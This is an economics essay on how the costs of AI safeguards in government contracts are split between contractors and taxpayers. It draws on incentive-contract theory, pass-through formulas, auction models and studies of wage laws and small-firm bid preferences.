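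The split also applies to savings, which is a problem if the agency can't check the safeguards. A contractor that drops a $1 million round of testing keeps $400,000, just as it would if its engineers had saved $1 million by finding a cheaper way to do the same tests. The agency can reduce this temptation by reimbursing the tests separately, outside the formula.

### Laffont and Tirole's trade-off

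The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how much of a firm's cost the government should repay in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is what the work would cost if the firm made no effort to economise and e is the amount its effort saves. The government can audit C but doesn't know β or e, so it can't tell an efficient firm making little effort from an inefficient firm making a lot.

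Finding savings takes effort that is unpleasant or expensive for the firm, and each further dollar saved takes more effort than the last. If the firm keeps a fraction b of what it saves, it cuts costs until saving another dollar takes effort it would pay b dollars to avoid. Under a fixed price, b is 1, so the firm makes every saving that is worth the effort. Under full reimbursement, b is 0, so the firm has no financial reason to look for savings. In the incentive contract above, b is 0.4 until the ceiling applies.

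The drawback of a fixed price is that the government has to set it without knowing β. Suppose some firms can build a safeguard for $1 million and others need $1.6 million, and an agency negotiating with a single supplier thinks the two are equally likely. To be sure of getting the safeguard, it has to offer $1.6 million. If the supplier has low costs, its shareholders keep $600,000 of taxpayers' money.

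With full reimbursement, the agency pays the actual cost, which would average $1.3 million without waste. If careless spending adds $200,000, the average rises to $1.5 million, and reimbursement is still cheaper for taxpayers than the fixed price. If it adds $400,000, the average rises to $1.7 million, and the fixed price is cheaper. The choice therefore depends on whether careless spending would add more than the agency would overpay under a fixed price because it doesn't know the contractor's costs.

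Laffont and Tirole's solution is for the government to offer a menu of contracts. A firm that knows its costs are low chooses a fixed price, because it expects to keep large savings. A firm with high costs accepts a smaller share of the savings in return for more reimbursement. The government learns something about the firm from its choice and gives away less money than it would with one fixed price for every firm. A menu is harder to use when the supplier doesn't yet know what a safeguard will cost, which must often be the case with new AI systems.

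The basic model also leaves out the firm's dislike of risk. A small contractor may want a substantial premium to agree to a fixed price for an untried safeguard, and taxpayers then pay that premium even if nothing goes wrong.

Strong incentives to cut costs can also put quality at risk. In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), Laffont and Tirole found that such incentives conflict with incentives to supply quality when the buyer can judge quality only after using the product. This is true of many AI safeguards, since an agency may not discover that a filter is weak until it fails.

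These arguments favour reimbursement or sharing for a safeguard that nobody has built before, and a fixed price for routine work such as access logs, where costs are predictable and an agency can easily check that the logs exist. The White House order justified its general preference for fixed prices by citing "unpredictable costs, bloated overhead, and weak performance incentives", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*. Reimbursement does have these weaknesses, but if costs are unpredictable because the work is new, a fixed price leaves them just as unpredictable and shifts the risk from the government to the contractor.

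### When the government adds a duty midway

A fixed price can change if the government changes what it is buying. Under the standard changes clause for custom work, a contracting officer can order a change within the general scope of the contract, and the contractor can claim an equitable adjustment, a revision of the price or schedule to reflect the effect of the change.

Suppose an agency orders a new system of query records for its custom AI software. The contractor spends $80,000 building the system and $30,000 retesting other functions. It can claim both amounts because the clause covers increased costs in any part of the work under the contract, including parts the order didn't mention. Complexity costs are therefore easier to recover here than under most other arrangements. But if the contractor also has to retest a related product it sells to hospitals, the agency owes it nothing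 for that retesting.

The contractor normally has 30 days to assert its claim to an adjustment, and it must prove that the order caused the cost. It can't charge for records it already planned to create, or for a duty that the original contract imposed in vaguer terms. If the two sides disagree about payment, the contractor must continue the work while it pursues its claim, so it finances the safeguard until the dispute ends.

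Reimbursement also depends on whether the government acts as a customer or as a lawmaker. If Congress passed a safety law for all AI companies, a contractor that had already signed a fixed-price contract would usually bear the cost, because courts don't treat a general law as a change to a particular contract. Some contracts have clauses that shift such costs to the government, as many service contracts do for increases in legal minimum wages. A bidder that expects an AI law could ask for a similar clause.

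The document tool is a commercial service, and standard commercial terms require both sides to agree in writing to any change. So the 200-person company can ask for more money before it accepts the GSA AI clause in an existing contract. But it has little bargaining power if the department can decline to renew the contract next year or if the company could lose its place on GSA's schedule.

### Why agencies rarely see the cost

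To negotiate any of these prices well, an agency needs to know what the safeguards cost, but for commercial products it usually doesn't know. The price is fixed, so the contractor doesn't bill for its expenses, and the agency judges the price against catalogues, earlier purchases and competing offers. If a supplier adds $60,000 a year for the GSA clause, the contracting officer can compare the new price with others but can't see whether the clause cost the supplier $100,000 or $20,000.

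Certified cost or pricing data would show more. The procurement lawyer Dan Ramish described them in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) as all the facts that a prudent buyer and seller would expect to affect the negotiation. They can include vendor quotes, operating costs and management decisions that will change those costs. For the document tool, they might include the engineers' hours, the auditor's quote and a plan to sell the same filter to hospitals. The supplier must certify that the data are accurate, complete and current, and the government can later reduce the price if they were not. The agency might still have to ask the supplier to list safeguards separately, since a general breakdown of labour costs would not necessarily identify them.

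Congress requires such data mainly where competition is too weak to keep the price down, and it exempts commercial products regardless of contract size. It has also narrowed the requirement for defence contracts. Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) reported that the threshold rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026. Older contracts keep the old threshold, so a contractor could still have to provide certified data if a costly new AI duty is added to one. Below the threshold, contracting officers may ask for uncertified data and must still find the price fair and reasonable.

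A second change, section 1826 of the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, goes further. It exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors from certified data and from the Part 31 cost principles, with no limit on contract value. According to The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), a firm qualifies if, for at least a year, it has had no defence contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards, which prescribe how large contractors measure and assign their costs. Small businesses qualify automatically, and so do many software and AI companies. The exemption also covers subcontractors, so an AI developer could withhold certified data from a prime contractor that must certify its own.

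Ramish cited an estimate from George Mason University that only 7.5 percent of the defence industrial base could not qualify. The defence department has since raised the threshold for full coverage by the standards to $100 million, according to Redstone GCI's *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million*, which should let more firms qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to civilian agencies. Defence officials can waive it, but they must justify the waiver in writing and notify Congress, and Ramish expected waivers to be rare. He also expected the department to write shorter rules on allowable costs, because separate laws still prohibit it from paying for items such as alcohol. Until it does, a nontraditional firm with a cost-reimbursement contract would be wise to settle in the contract which safeguards the government will pay for.

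*How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) argued before the law passed that less disclosure would raise prices. Its best evidence came from spare parts. The defence department's inspector general found that TransDigm, a parts supplier, had made $20.8 million in excess profits, helped by the high threshold and other gaps in the disclosure law. The company had kept 95 percent of its military contracts below the threshold. In another case, Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser, and officials had not checked the data they used in the negotiation.

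These cases show that some sellers overcharge when officials can't or don't check their costs, but not how much prices rise on average, because inspectors tend to look where they suspect a problem. Spare parts also differ from AI services, which may have several competing suppliers. Toh and Gledhill replied in effect that a handful of companies control the market for the most advanced models, and that the military buys a growing number of AI systems without competition. They acknowledged that many AI contracts would exceed even $10 million, so the commercial exemption probably matters more for AI than the threshold does. The exemption covers products "of a type" that the public buys, and the Army has used it for licences to Maven, Palantir's AI system for analysing military sensor data.

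Supporters of the higher threshold answered that firms can't easily put a figure on intangible investments such as training and software development. Toh and Gledhill replied that firms track these costs anyway. Both sides are partly right about AI safeguards, because a firm knows what it pays its engineers but may have no record of how they divided their time between safety and ordinary product work. Disclosure also costs money. Ramish described the policies, training and legal risk it involves, and a contractor may pass those costs to the government too.

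The defence department is looking for another way to see its suppliers' costs. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*, reported that Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg had ordered the development of software to automate access to contractors' financial systems. This access could replace some of the paperwork, but it would reveal the cost of a safeguard only if the contractor's accounts record safeguards separately.

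### The British rules for contracts without competition

Under Britain's Defence Reform Act 2014, the price of a defence contract awarded without competition generally equals the allowable costs plus a regulated rate of profit on them. A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable in the circumstances. These tests closely resemble the American ones. The main difference is that Britain also uses this formula for fixed prices, based on estimated costs, whereas in the United States the cost principles only guide the negotiation of a fixed price.

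At a profit rate of 8 percent, £1 million of safeguards in the accepted estimate would add £1.08 million to the price. Pass-through is 108 percent because the public pays the whole expected cost plus a profit for the supplier's owners. In return, the defence ministry sees the estimate, and suppliers with larger contracts must also report their actual costs. Amendments in 2024 permitted other pricing methods for products that the supplier also sells on an open market, so a British official buying a finished AI tool may see no more of its safety costs than an American official would.

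## How competition turns compliance costs into higher bids or lower profits

A firm that isn't reimbursed for its safeguards can still try to recover the cost by bidding higher in the next competition. How much higher it can bid depends on how the buyer and rival sellers would respond. Economists have a short formula for this in markets with many buyers and sellers, but many government contracts attract only a few bidders, and a simple auction model describes those better.

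### The formula for a competitive market

If there are so many sellers that none can influence the price alone, pass-through is:

Pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise.

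Suppose the supply elasticity for document tools is 1.5 and the demand elasticity is 1. The formula then gives 1.5 ÷ 2.5, so the price rises by 60 percent of the safeguard's cost. If the safeguard costs 1 percent of the price of each licence, the price rises by 0.6 percent and buyers order 0.6 percent fewer licences. Sellers are left with 0.4 percent less per licence after paying for the safeguard, so they offer 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 percent fewer. The price settles there because the two quantities match. After a smaller increase, buyers would want more licences than sellers offered, and the price would keep rising.

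The side with fewer alternatives bears more of the cost. If the department needs a licence for every claims officer whatever the price, its demand elasticity is 0 and it pays the full cost. If it has a fixed software budget, it buys about 1 percent fewer licences when the price rises 1 percent, an elasticity of 1. Sellers usually have more alternatives over several years than over a few months, because they can move their engineers to other products, so they may absorb most of a new cost at first and pass on more of it later.

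*Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extended this theory to markets with little competition. It traced the competitive version to work that Fleeming Jenkin published in the early 1870s. Jenkin also found that the way a cost is split between buyer and seller doesn't depend on which of them pays it initially. With pass-through of 60 percent, a $100,000 safeguard raises the price by $60,000 if the contractor pays for it. If the department pays for it directly, the price falls by $40,000, so the department is still $60,000 worse off. This holds only if both sides know the terms before they agree on a price, so it doesn't apply when GSA adds its AI clause to a signed fixed-price contract.

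### When there is only one seller

A monopolist already charges its most profitable price, so it has to weigh any increase against lost sales. Suppose the department would buy 400 licences at $600 a year each, and one fewer for every dollar added to the price (linear demand). Each licence costs the seller $200 a year to supply, however many it sells. At $600, the seller earns $400 on each of 400 licences, or $160,000 a year. It would earn slightly less at $590 or $610.

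A safeguard then adds $100 to the cost of each licence. If the seller leaves the price at $600, its profit falls to $120,000. If it raises the price by the full $100, it sells only 300 licences and again earns $120,000. Its most profitable price is $650, at which it sells 350 licences and earns $122,500. The seller therefore passes on half the added cost, as it would with any other numbers as long as demand is linear and the cost per licence is constant.

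The seller still loses twice as much as the department. It loses $37,500 of profit, while the department loses $18,750, of which $17,500 is the higher price on the licences it still buys and the rest is what it would have gained from the 50 it no longer buys. Together they lose $56,250, although the safeguards cost only $35,000. The losses exceed the cost because the monopolist was already selling too few licences and now sells even fewer.

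The one-half result depends on the shape of demand. In Weyl and Fabinger's general formula, a monopolist can pass on 100 percent or more of a cost increase if some buyers would pay far more than others, because the buyers who remain after a price rise are those who value the product most. They expected this pattern for niche products, and lower pass-through for practical products that save every user about the same amount of money. A document tool that saves each claims officer an hour a day is probably closer to the second type.

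Markets for advanced AI models lie between these extremes. *The Pass-through of Retail Crime* (2024), which applied the same theory to the costs of crime for shops, listed four influences on pass-through: the two elasticities, the shape of demand and how strongly firms compete. In one standard model, firms decide how much to sell and the market sets the price. If demand is linear and unit costs are constant, n identical firms pass on n ÷ (n + 1) of a cost they all face, which is 67 percent with two firms, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. Stronger competition therefore increases pass-through, because it leaves firms with thinner margins from which to absorb a cost.

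### Sellers that can leave and sellers that can't

A company with many other customers has an elastic supply to the government. In court filings, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forecast more than $500 million in recurring public-sector revenue for 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. It later reported $17 billion in revenue for a single quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At that pace, the forecast public-sector revenue would be about 0.7 percent of its annual sales. If a requirement cost such a company more than it earned from government work, it could give up the work and lose very little revenue. An agency that wants to keep it as a supplier has to pay a price that covers the cost of the requirement.

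Anthropic refused a government buyer's terms in 2026, but the dispute was about how the government could use its models, not compliance costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company would not permit every lawful use because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence department designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

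The refusal put much more than government revenue at risk. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The dispute disrupted negotiations worth roughly $180 million with financial institutions, and one customer halved a $10 million contract. Anthropic wanted the court to block the designation, so it had a reason to make the damage look large. A firm that doesn't bid would not normally expect to be blacklisted. Still, a developer that fears retaliation may accept a larger compliance cost than the small share of its revenue that comes from government would suggest.

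Agencies can also switch developers, so if a requirement raises only one developer's costs, that developer can pass on little of the increase. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model in a system for the Food and Drug Administration. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* named OpenAI, Google and xAI as rivals that could take over Anthropic's government work. If a requirement raises every developer's costs, an agency can avoid the added cost only by buying less AI.

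A firm that depends on public contracts is less able to turn them down. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, had revenue of $11.2 billion in fiscal year 2026, down 6.4 percent from the year before, and Quartz (2026) linked the fall to slow federal procurement. Its net income was $851 million, or 7.6 percent of revenue. A new cost equal to 1 percent of revenue would be $112 million. Before any tax saving, that is about 13 percent of net income. If the firm couldn't recover the cost, it would probably accept the lower profit, because it could hardly replace its main customer.

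If the demand elasticity is 1, the formula gives a pass-through of 90 percent for sellers with a supply elasticity of 9 and 33 percent for those with 0.5. But pass-through depends on the whole market, not on each firm's situation. If an agency needs both kinds of seller and pays them all the same price, that price must be high enough to keep those that could leave. The dependent firms then recover more of their costs than they could have on their own.

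Leaving one purchasing agency is also easier than leaving the government market. Will reported that companies commenting on GSA's June draft warned that they might have to pursue government work outside GSA. GSA would then have to pay more or accept fewer sellers, even if other agencies kept the same suppliers. Sellers would lose this advantage if the other agencies adopted the same clause.

### Bidding for a single contract

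When an agency buys one custom system, it holds a competition, and the price depends on how close the bidders' costs are. The agency doesn't buy slightly less of the system when the price goes up.

Suppose each bidder's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $8 million and $11 million, and no bidder knows the others' costs. In an open auction, the price falls until only one bidder is left. The last rival gives up when the price reaches its own cost, so the winner receives a price equal to the second-lowest cost. On average, five bidders' costs divide the $3 million range into six equal gaps of $0.5 million. The second-lowest cost is two gaps above $8 million, at $9 million. For n bidders, the formula is:

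Expected price = 8 + 3 × 2 ÷ (n + 1), in millions of dollars

Agencies more often ask for sealed bids. Each bidder then adds a margin to its cost, because a bid equal to its cost would earn no profit. Under these assumptions, its best margin is the difference between $11 million and its cost, divided by the number of bidders. The lowest of five costs averages $8.5 million, so the average winning bid is 8.5 + 2.5 ÷ 5 = $9 million. The expected price is therefore the same as in the open auction.

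| Bidders | Winner's average cost | Expected price | Winner's average profit | Average profit per bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9.00 million | $10.00 million | $1.00 million | $0.50 million |
| 3 | $8.75 million | $9.50 million | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| 4 | $8.60 million | $9.20 million | $0.60 million | $0.15 million |
| 5 | $8.50 million | $9.00 million | $0.50 million | $0.10 million |
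| 10 | $8.27 million | $8.55 million | $0.27 million | $0.03 million |

If the agency adds a safeguard that would cost any winner $0.2 million, all costs rise by that amount, including the second-lowest. With five bidders, the expected price therefore rises from $9.0 million to $9.2 million. The winner earns as much as before and taxpayers pay for the whole safeguard, so pass-through is 100 percent.

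If the requirement also drives away two of the five bidders at random, the expected price rises to $9.7 million. The agency pays $0.7 million more for a safeguard that costs $0.2 million, so pass-through is 350 percent. Half of the remaining $0.5 million covers higher production costs, because the most efficient of three bidders has higher costs on average than the most efficient of five, and half is additional profit for the winner.

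How much the open-auction price rises depends on which bidders leave. It rises by only $0.2 million if the two with the highest costs leave, because they would not have set the price anyway, but by $1.2 million if the two with the lowest costs leave. Small firms may well be among the lowest-cost bidders because they have less overhead, so their departure could be expensive for the agency. Departures also have less effect when there are more bidders: going from ten to eight raises the expected price by about $0.12 million, compared with $0.5 million for going from five to three.

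### When one bidder already complies

Requirements rarely cost every bidder the same. A firm with a FedRAMP authorisation may already have most of the controls for separating government data, while a newcomer has to build them.

Suppose an incumbent could do the work for $9.0 million and a newcomer for $9.3 million. The incumbent wins, and the newcomer's cost sets the price at $9.3 million. The effect of a $0.2 million requirement depends on which firm still has to spend that money to comply.

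| Who has to spend $0.2 million | Price | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bidder | $9.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Both bidders | $9.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Only the newcomer | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Only the incumbent | $9.3 million | $0.1 million |

If only the newcomer has to spend more, the price rises from $9.3 million to $9.5 million. The agency pays the extra $0.2 million to the incumbent, which already had the safeguard and keeps the money as profit. If only the incumbent has to spend more, perhaps because its old system is hard to adapt, its shareholders bear the whole cost and the price doesn't change.

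The agency pays the same $9.5 million whether both bidders have to spend the money or only the newcomer does, so it can't tell from the price whether it is paying for new safeguards or paying more because the established firm faces weaker competition. An established firm can also gain from a strict requirement, so its support is weak evidence that the requirement is worth its price.

The incumbent may deserve its extra profit. It may have paid for its safeguards years earlier, when no customer would pay more for them, and the prospect of this profit encourages firms to invest before a rule forces them to. But the size of the profit depends on the newcomer's cost, so the incumbent would earn the same $0.2 million whether its safeguards had cost $20,000 or $2 million.

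### Fixed costs, small firms and the decision to bid

The pass-through formulas apply to costs that grow with sales. A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, can leave the price unchanged unless it is large enough to drive a seller out. If the monopolist in the earlier example has to pay $100,000 for an audit and has no other new costs, its most profitable price is still $600. Its profit falls from $160,000 to $60,000, and the department pays nothing more. But if the audit cost $170,000, the seller would lose money at any price and would stop selling to the department.

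Small firms reach this point much sooner. Suppose the audit, legal advice and on-call staff cost every firm $200,000 a year, regardless of size, and firms normally make a profit of 8 percent of revenue before this cost.

| Annual revenue | Cost divided by revenue | Profit before the cost | Profit after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10 percent | $160,000 | −$40,000 |
| $20 million | 1 percent | $1.6 million | $1.4 million |
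| $200 million | 0.1 percent | $16 million | $15.8 million |

If these firms compete for the same work, the smallest can't raise its prices by the 10 percent needed to restore its profit. Its owners have to absorb the loss, find more customers or leave the market. A firm with an 8 percent margin needs revenue of at least $2.5 million to cover the cost. Small companies raised the same concern about the defence department's cybersecurity certification.

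Firms must pay some fixed costs before they can bid. Suppose each firm needs a $0.2 million certificate to enter the auction and doesn't yet know its own cost of doing the work. With five bidders, each has a one-in-five chance of winning an average profit of $0.5 million, so it can expect $0.1 million. That is less than the certificate costs, so five firms would not all buy one. With four bidders, each could expect $0.15 million, still too little. With three, each could expect $0.25 million, so three firms would enter.

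Once those firms have bought their certificates, they can't recover the money by refusing to bid low, so the cost of certification doesn't directly affect their bids. The expected price still rises from $9.0 million to $9.5 million because there are two fewer competitors. If the winner must also spend $0.2 million on safeguards during the contract, the expected price rises to $9.7 million, the same as in the earlier example.

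An agency can reduce this effect by accepting the same certificate in several competitions. If one certificate covers two such contracts, it costs a firm $0.1 million per contract, and five bidders would just break even. The agency could also pay for the certificates itself. Five would cost it $1 million, more than the $0.5 million it would save on a single contract but less than it would save on three. This calculation assumes that all five firms bid each time and that their certificates remain valid throughout.

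### Where these assumptions fail

The auction model assumes that bidders compete independently, the agency chooses the lowest price, and the winner does the work for that price. Each of these assumptions can fail when an agency buys AI.

With only one bidder, the price is limited by the most the agency would pay before cancelling the purchase or doing the work itself. If that is $11 million and the seller knows it, the price is $11 million before and after a requirement that adds $0.2 million to the seller's costs, and the seller absorbs the full amount. Low pass-through can therefore be a sign that the agency was already paying too much. In practice, the seller may not know the agency's limit and may use the new requirement to argue for a higher price.

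Many agencies score bids on quality as well as price. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example spends $0.2 million on better tests of its model, and the evaluators treat those tests as worth $0.6 million. The newcomer's cost rises to $9.5 million, but it can now beat the incumbent at any price below $9.6 million. The department may pay $0.3 million more than before for an improvement it values at $0.6 million, which is a good bargain provided the evaluators can recognise a good test. If they can't, the firm with the best-written proposal may collect the same premium.

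A firm may also bid below its cost to win follow-on work. If both bidders expect $1 million of profit from renewals, each can lower its first bid by $1 million. They may leave the cost of the safeguards out of that bid too, and recover it at renewal, when switching suppliers would be expensive for the department. Pass-through then looks like zero for several years.

Introductory AI prices make this problem worse. In October 2026, GSA signed its first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, its programme for buying software on common terms for the whole government (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The supplier, (US)AI, offered significant discounts until 30 September 2028. Anthropic offered the defence department its models at "nominal cost" while the department moved to other suppliers. The companies had different reasons,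 but neither price shows much about what safeguards cost or who will pay for them later.

Renegotiation weakens the model further. If a bidder expects the agency to order changes, it can bid $9.0 million for work that will cost it $9.2 million and hope to recover the difference through claims for more money. The agency may then choose the firm that is best at making claims rather than the one with the lowest costs. New safeguards add another risk because nobody knows exactly what they will cost. The bidder that underestimates this cost most has the best chance of winning, and must then take the loss, ask for a higher price or do less of the work that the agency can't easily check.

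## What studies of regulated public contracts found about prices and bidders

The auction examples rest on assumptions about how firms react to a new requirement. Economists have tested such reactions mostly in contracts for roads, schools and housing, because governments award many of these and publish the bids. A requirement can affect the price the government pays, the number of firms that bid and how well the winner does the work. Most studies measure the price at the award, fewer count the bidders, and only a handful track the work to completion.

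### Wage laws and the price of public construction

Prevailing-wage laws set minimum pay for each trade on public construction projects, based on local rates. Like an AI safety clause, they add a duty that private customers usually don't ask for. Before Kentucky repealed its law in January 2017, the legislature's researchers estimated that the law added 7.9 percent to the cost of building schools. They multiplied the gap between the required wages and the wages contractors would otherwise pay (25.7 percent) by labour's share of construction costs (30.7 percent). This calculation assumes that the public pays the whole difference and that contractors change nothing else when wages rise.

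Duncan, Gigstad and Manzo (2022), in *Prevailing Wage Repeal, Highway Construction Costs, and Bid Competition in Kentucky*, studied bids for road paving before and after the state repealed its prevailing wage law. The repeal affected only projects funded entirely by the state, because federally funded projects still had to follow a federal wage law. They tested whether the gap between the lowest bids on 1,783 state projects and 372 federal ones from 2014 to 2020 changed after the repeal, adjusting for job size, asphalt prices and lasting differences between contractors. They found no statistically significant change in that gap or in the number of bidders.

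There are two possible explanations for this. Union rates were already the norm for some paving jobs in the urban counties, so wages may not have fallen, and contractors would have had no saving to pass on. Or wages may have fallen and the contractors kept the money, which is plausible in a market where three firms made the lowest bid on 39 percent of the projects. In that case, pass-through would be close to zero, and the money would have gone from workers to the contractors' owners. Bid records don't show wages, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

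The comparison has other weaknesses. The federal projects were larger and more complex, and a bid can differ from the final cost. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that the effect was zero. One of the three authors worked for a fair-contracting foundation and another for the Illinois Economic Policy Institute, which has published criticism of such repeals.

Results from other states are mixed. In *How Repealing West Virginia's Prevailing Wage Law Affected the Cost of Public Construction*, Clark and Tester found that the cost of schools per square foot fell by 7.3 percent after the state dropped its wage requirement. That is close to the Kentucky forecast, but they warned that the size of the fall depended on which years and schools they included. In northern Indiana, the Midwest Economic Policy Institute, or MEPI (2018), found no significant change in the average cost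 of a school project after repeal. The average number of bidders there went from 3.0 to 2.9.

The Illinois institute, ILEPI (2023), counted 85 percent of peer-reviewed studies since 2000 as finding no effect on the cost of traditional public works. This count gives small studies that could hardly have detected an effect the same weight as large ones. The studies are also not fully independent, since Duncan wrote or co-wrote at least five of those reviewed in the Kentucky paper. ILEPI suggested that effects are hard to find because labour makes up only 23 percent of construction costs. A 10 percent rise in wages would then add 2.3 percent to the total, which a small change in productivity or material prices could hide.

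Estimates for subsidised housing are higher, but some have obvious problems. Duncan and colleagues described a Californian study by Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal that put the increase in costs from wage rules at up to 37 percent. If labour were 31 percent of the cost of housing, wages would have to rise by about 120 percent to raise costs that much. The study left out floor area, and when Littlehale repeated it with measures of floor area and complexity, the estimate fell to between 5 and 7 percent. The Economic Policy Institute also called an estimate for subsidised housing implausible because it was larger than any possible saving on labour. New York City's Independent Budget Office (IBO) estimated an increase of 13 percent for affordable housing, or nearly $45,000 per home, after allowing for building size and other characteristics.

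A project labour agreement is a contract with the unions that covers pay and working conditions for a whole project, so it goes further than a wage law. Los Angeles required one for publicly supported housing projects with 65 or more homes. According to California YIMBY's *Construction Costs Up*, the economist Jason Ward found that these agreements raised costs by 21 percent, or $92,700 per home, and that projects with an agreement took eight months longer on average. California YIMBY campaigns for more housing, so it has a reason to publicise high estimates. The threshold also makes it harder to compare projects with and without agreements, because large buildings differ from small ones and a developer can avoid the requirement by planning 64 homes.

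These rules seem to have had little effect on the number of bidders. Duncan and colleagues reviewed five earlier studies of wage rules, and none found a lasting drop. In British Columbia, the number of bidders rose for a while. *Evaluating the Impact of Project Labor Agreements on the Cost of Affordable Housing Projects* (2026) cites Phillips and Waitzman, who found that labour agreements had no significant effect on the number of bidders after allowing for project size.

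The auction model predicts roughly this result, because a wage rule raises the cost of each hour worked for every bidder. The wage studies therefore give little reason to expect the same from fixed costs such as certification, which burden small firms most.

### Preferences for small firms

Some governments favour small firms when they award contracts. When California's programme for road contracts compares bids, it reduces a small firm's bid by 5 percent of the lowest bid from a large firm. If the lowest large bidder asks for $1 million, a small firm can win with a bid of up to $1.05 million, and the state pays it the full amount.

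The obvious cost is the extra $50,000. But a large firm that knows about the preference may bid lower to make up for it, which saves the state money. The preference also changes who bids, since more small firms have a chance of winning and some large firms decide a bid is no longer worth preparing.

Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, measured these effects together. They had complete data on 697 road projects from 2002 to 2005, including the firms that bought the project plans but didn't bid. They used the bids to infer each type of firm's costs of preparing a bid and doing the work, then simulated other preferences. The existing programme cost the state at most 1.5 percent more than having no preference. It changed the winner in only 5 percent of projects, but moved between 5 and 12 percent of profits from large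 firms to small ones on typical projects.

The most useful result for AI contracts is that a forecast of a rule's effect should account for how the rule changes who bids. In a model with a fixed set of bidders, giving small firms a quarter of the money for one common type of project required a bid discount of more than 50 percent and raised the state's cost by only 0.23 percent. When firms in the model could decide whether to bid, the same discount raised the cost by 7.8 percent because it kept large firms away. A discount of about 20 percent was then enough to reach the target, and it raised the cost by 3.2 percent.

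Asking current suppliers what they would charge is a flawed way for an agency to estimate the price of an AI clause. Like the model with fixed bidders, it leaves out the firms that would stop bidding and those that might start.

A clause with high fixed costs works like a preference for large firms, which is not always bad for the budget. For the same common type of project, Krasnokutskaya and Seim found that a 50 percent discount for large firms would have minimised the state's costs. On many other projects, small and large firms had similar costs. The effect of losing small bidders on the state's costs therefore depends on what they would have bid, which can't be inferred from their size alone.

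They also simulated lump-sum payments to firms that bid, combined with charges on others. A well-designed scheme lowered the state's costs more than a discount did, but it did so by taking the bidders' expected profits. When they kept large firms' profits the same as under the discount, the discount was the cheaper way to reach the target for small firms. This matters for proposals that agencies pay for small firms' certificates, because the result depends partly on whether the subsidy comes out of other firms' profits.

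Their figures for larger discounts come from a model, not from observed contracts, and they cautioned that the results were specific to California's mix of projects. Other economists reached less favourable conclusions. *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) also studied small-firm preferences in California's road auctions, and Krasnokutskaya and Seim listed it among the studies that found preferences costly. In later research, which Duncan and colleagues cited, Marion found that bids for state-funded construction fell by 5.6 percent after a law banned considering race and gender.

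Officials may also be reluctant to use an optional preference. In Virginia, officials can choose a small, women-owned or minority-owned supplier that isn't the cheapest. *Affirmative Action as a Cost Cutting Tool in Procurement Markets* (Mummalaneni 2023) found that they typically did so only when the price difference was small. If officials treat AI safety the same way, an optional preference for safer systems would seldom lead them to pay for an expensive safeguard.

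Preferences for domestic suppliers can be much larger, and Krasnokutskaya and Seim mentioned a 50 percent penalty on foreign bids for US defence contracts. A foreign bid of $1 million then counts as $1.5 million, so a domestic firm without domestic rivals could charge nearly $1.5 million and win. A ban on foreign components removes that limit on the firm's price. The terms on foreign control in GSA's AI clause could have a similar effect if the cheapest suitable model came from an excluded supplier, although the final text exempts many open-source components.

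### What more bidders do to price and performance

The US defence department had to advertise contracts online if it expected them to exceed $25,000. Contracts just below and just above that value are otherwise similar, so comparing them is an unusually good test of the effects of competition. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) used the threshold to study awards between $10,000 and $40,000.

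Advertising a contract raised the number of bids by about 60 percent and lowered the price by 6 percent. But it also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely. The winners of advertised contracts were 60 percent farther from the buying office and 14 percent less likely to be small businesses. Performance got worse mainly because different firms won, not because the same firms did worse work under pressure. The decline was concentrated in services and in purchases the researchers had classified as complex.

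For complex purchases, the overruns cost more than the lower prices saved. Carril and colleagues estimated that the department could save about $104 million a year, or 1.5 percent, by advertising nearly all purchases of fully specified products and few of the complex ones. The contracts they studied were small and went to the lowest bidder, so the percentages may not hold for a $10 million AI system that an agency chooses partly on quality. They counted overruns and delays, which appear in contract records, but those records may not show a weak safeguard.

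Even so, the finding weakens the argument that a safety clause must be harmful if it reduces the number of bidders. A clause that keeps out firms unable to do the work could raise the price at the award and still save money later. A test of whether a document tool reads claim forms correctly might keep out those firms, but a certificate that mainly requires money and a compliance department could exclude a good small firm and admit a bad large one.

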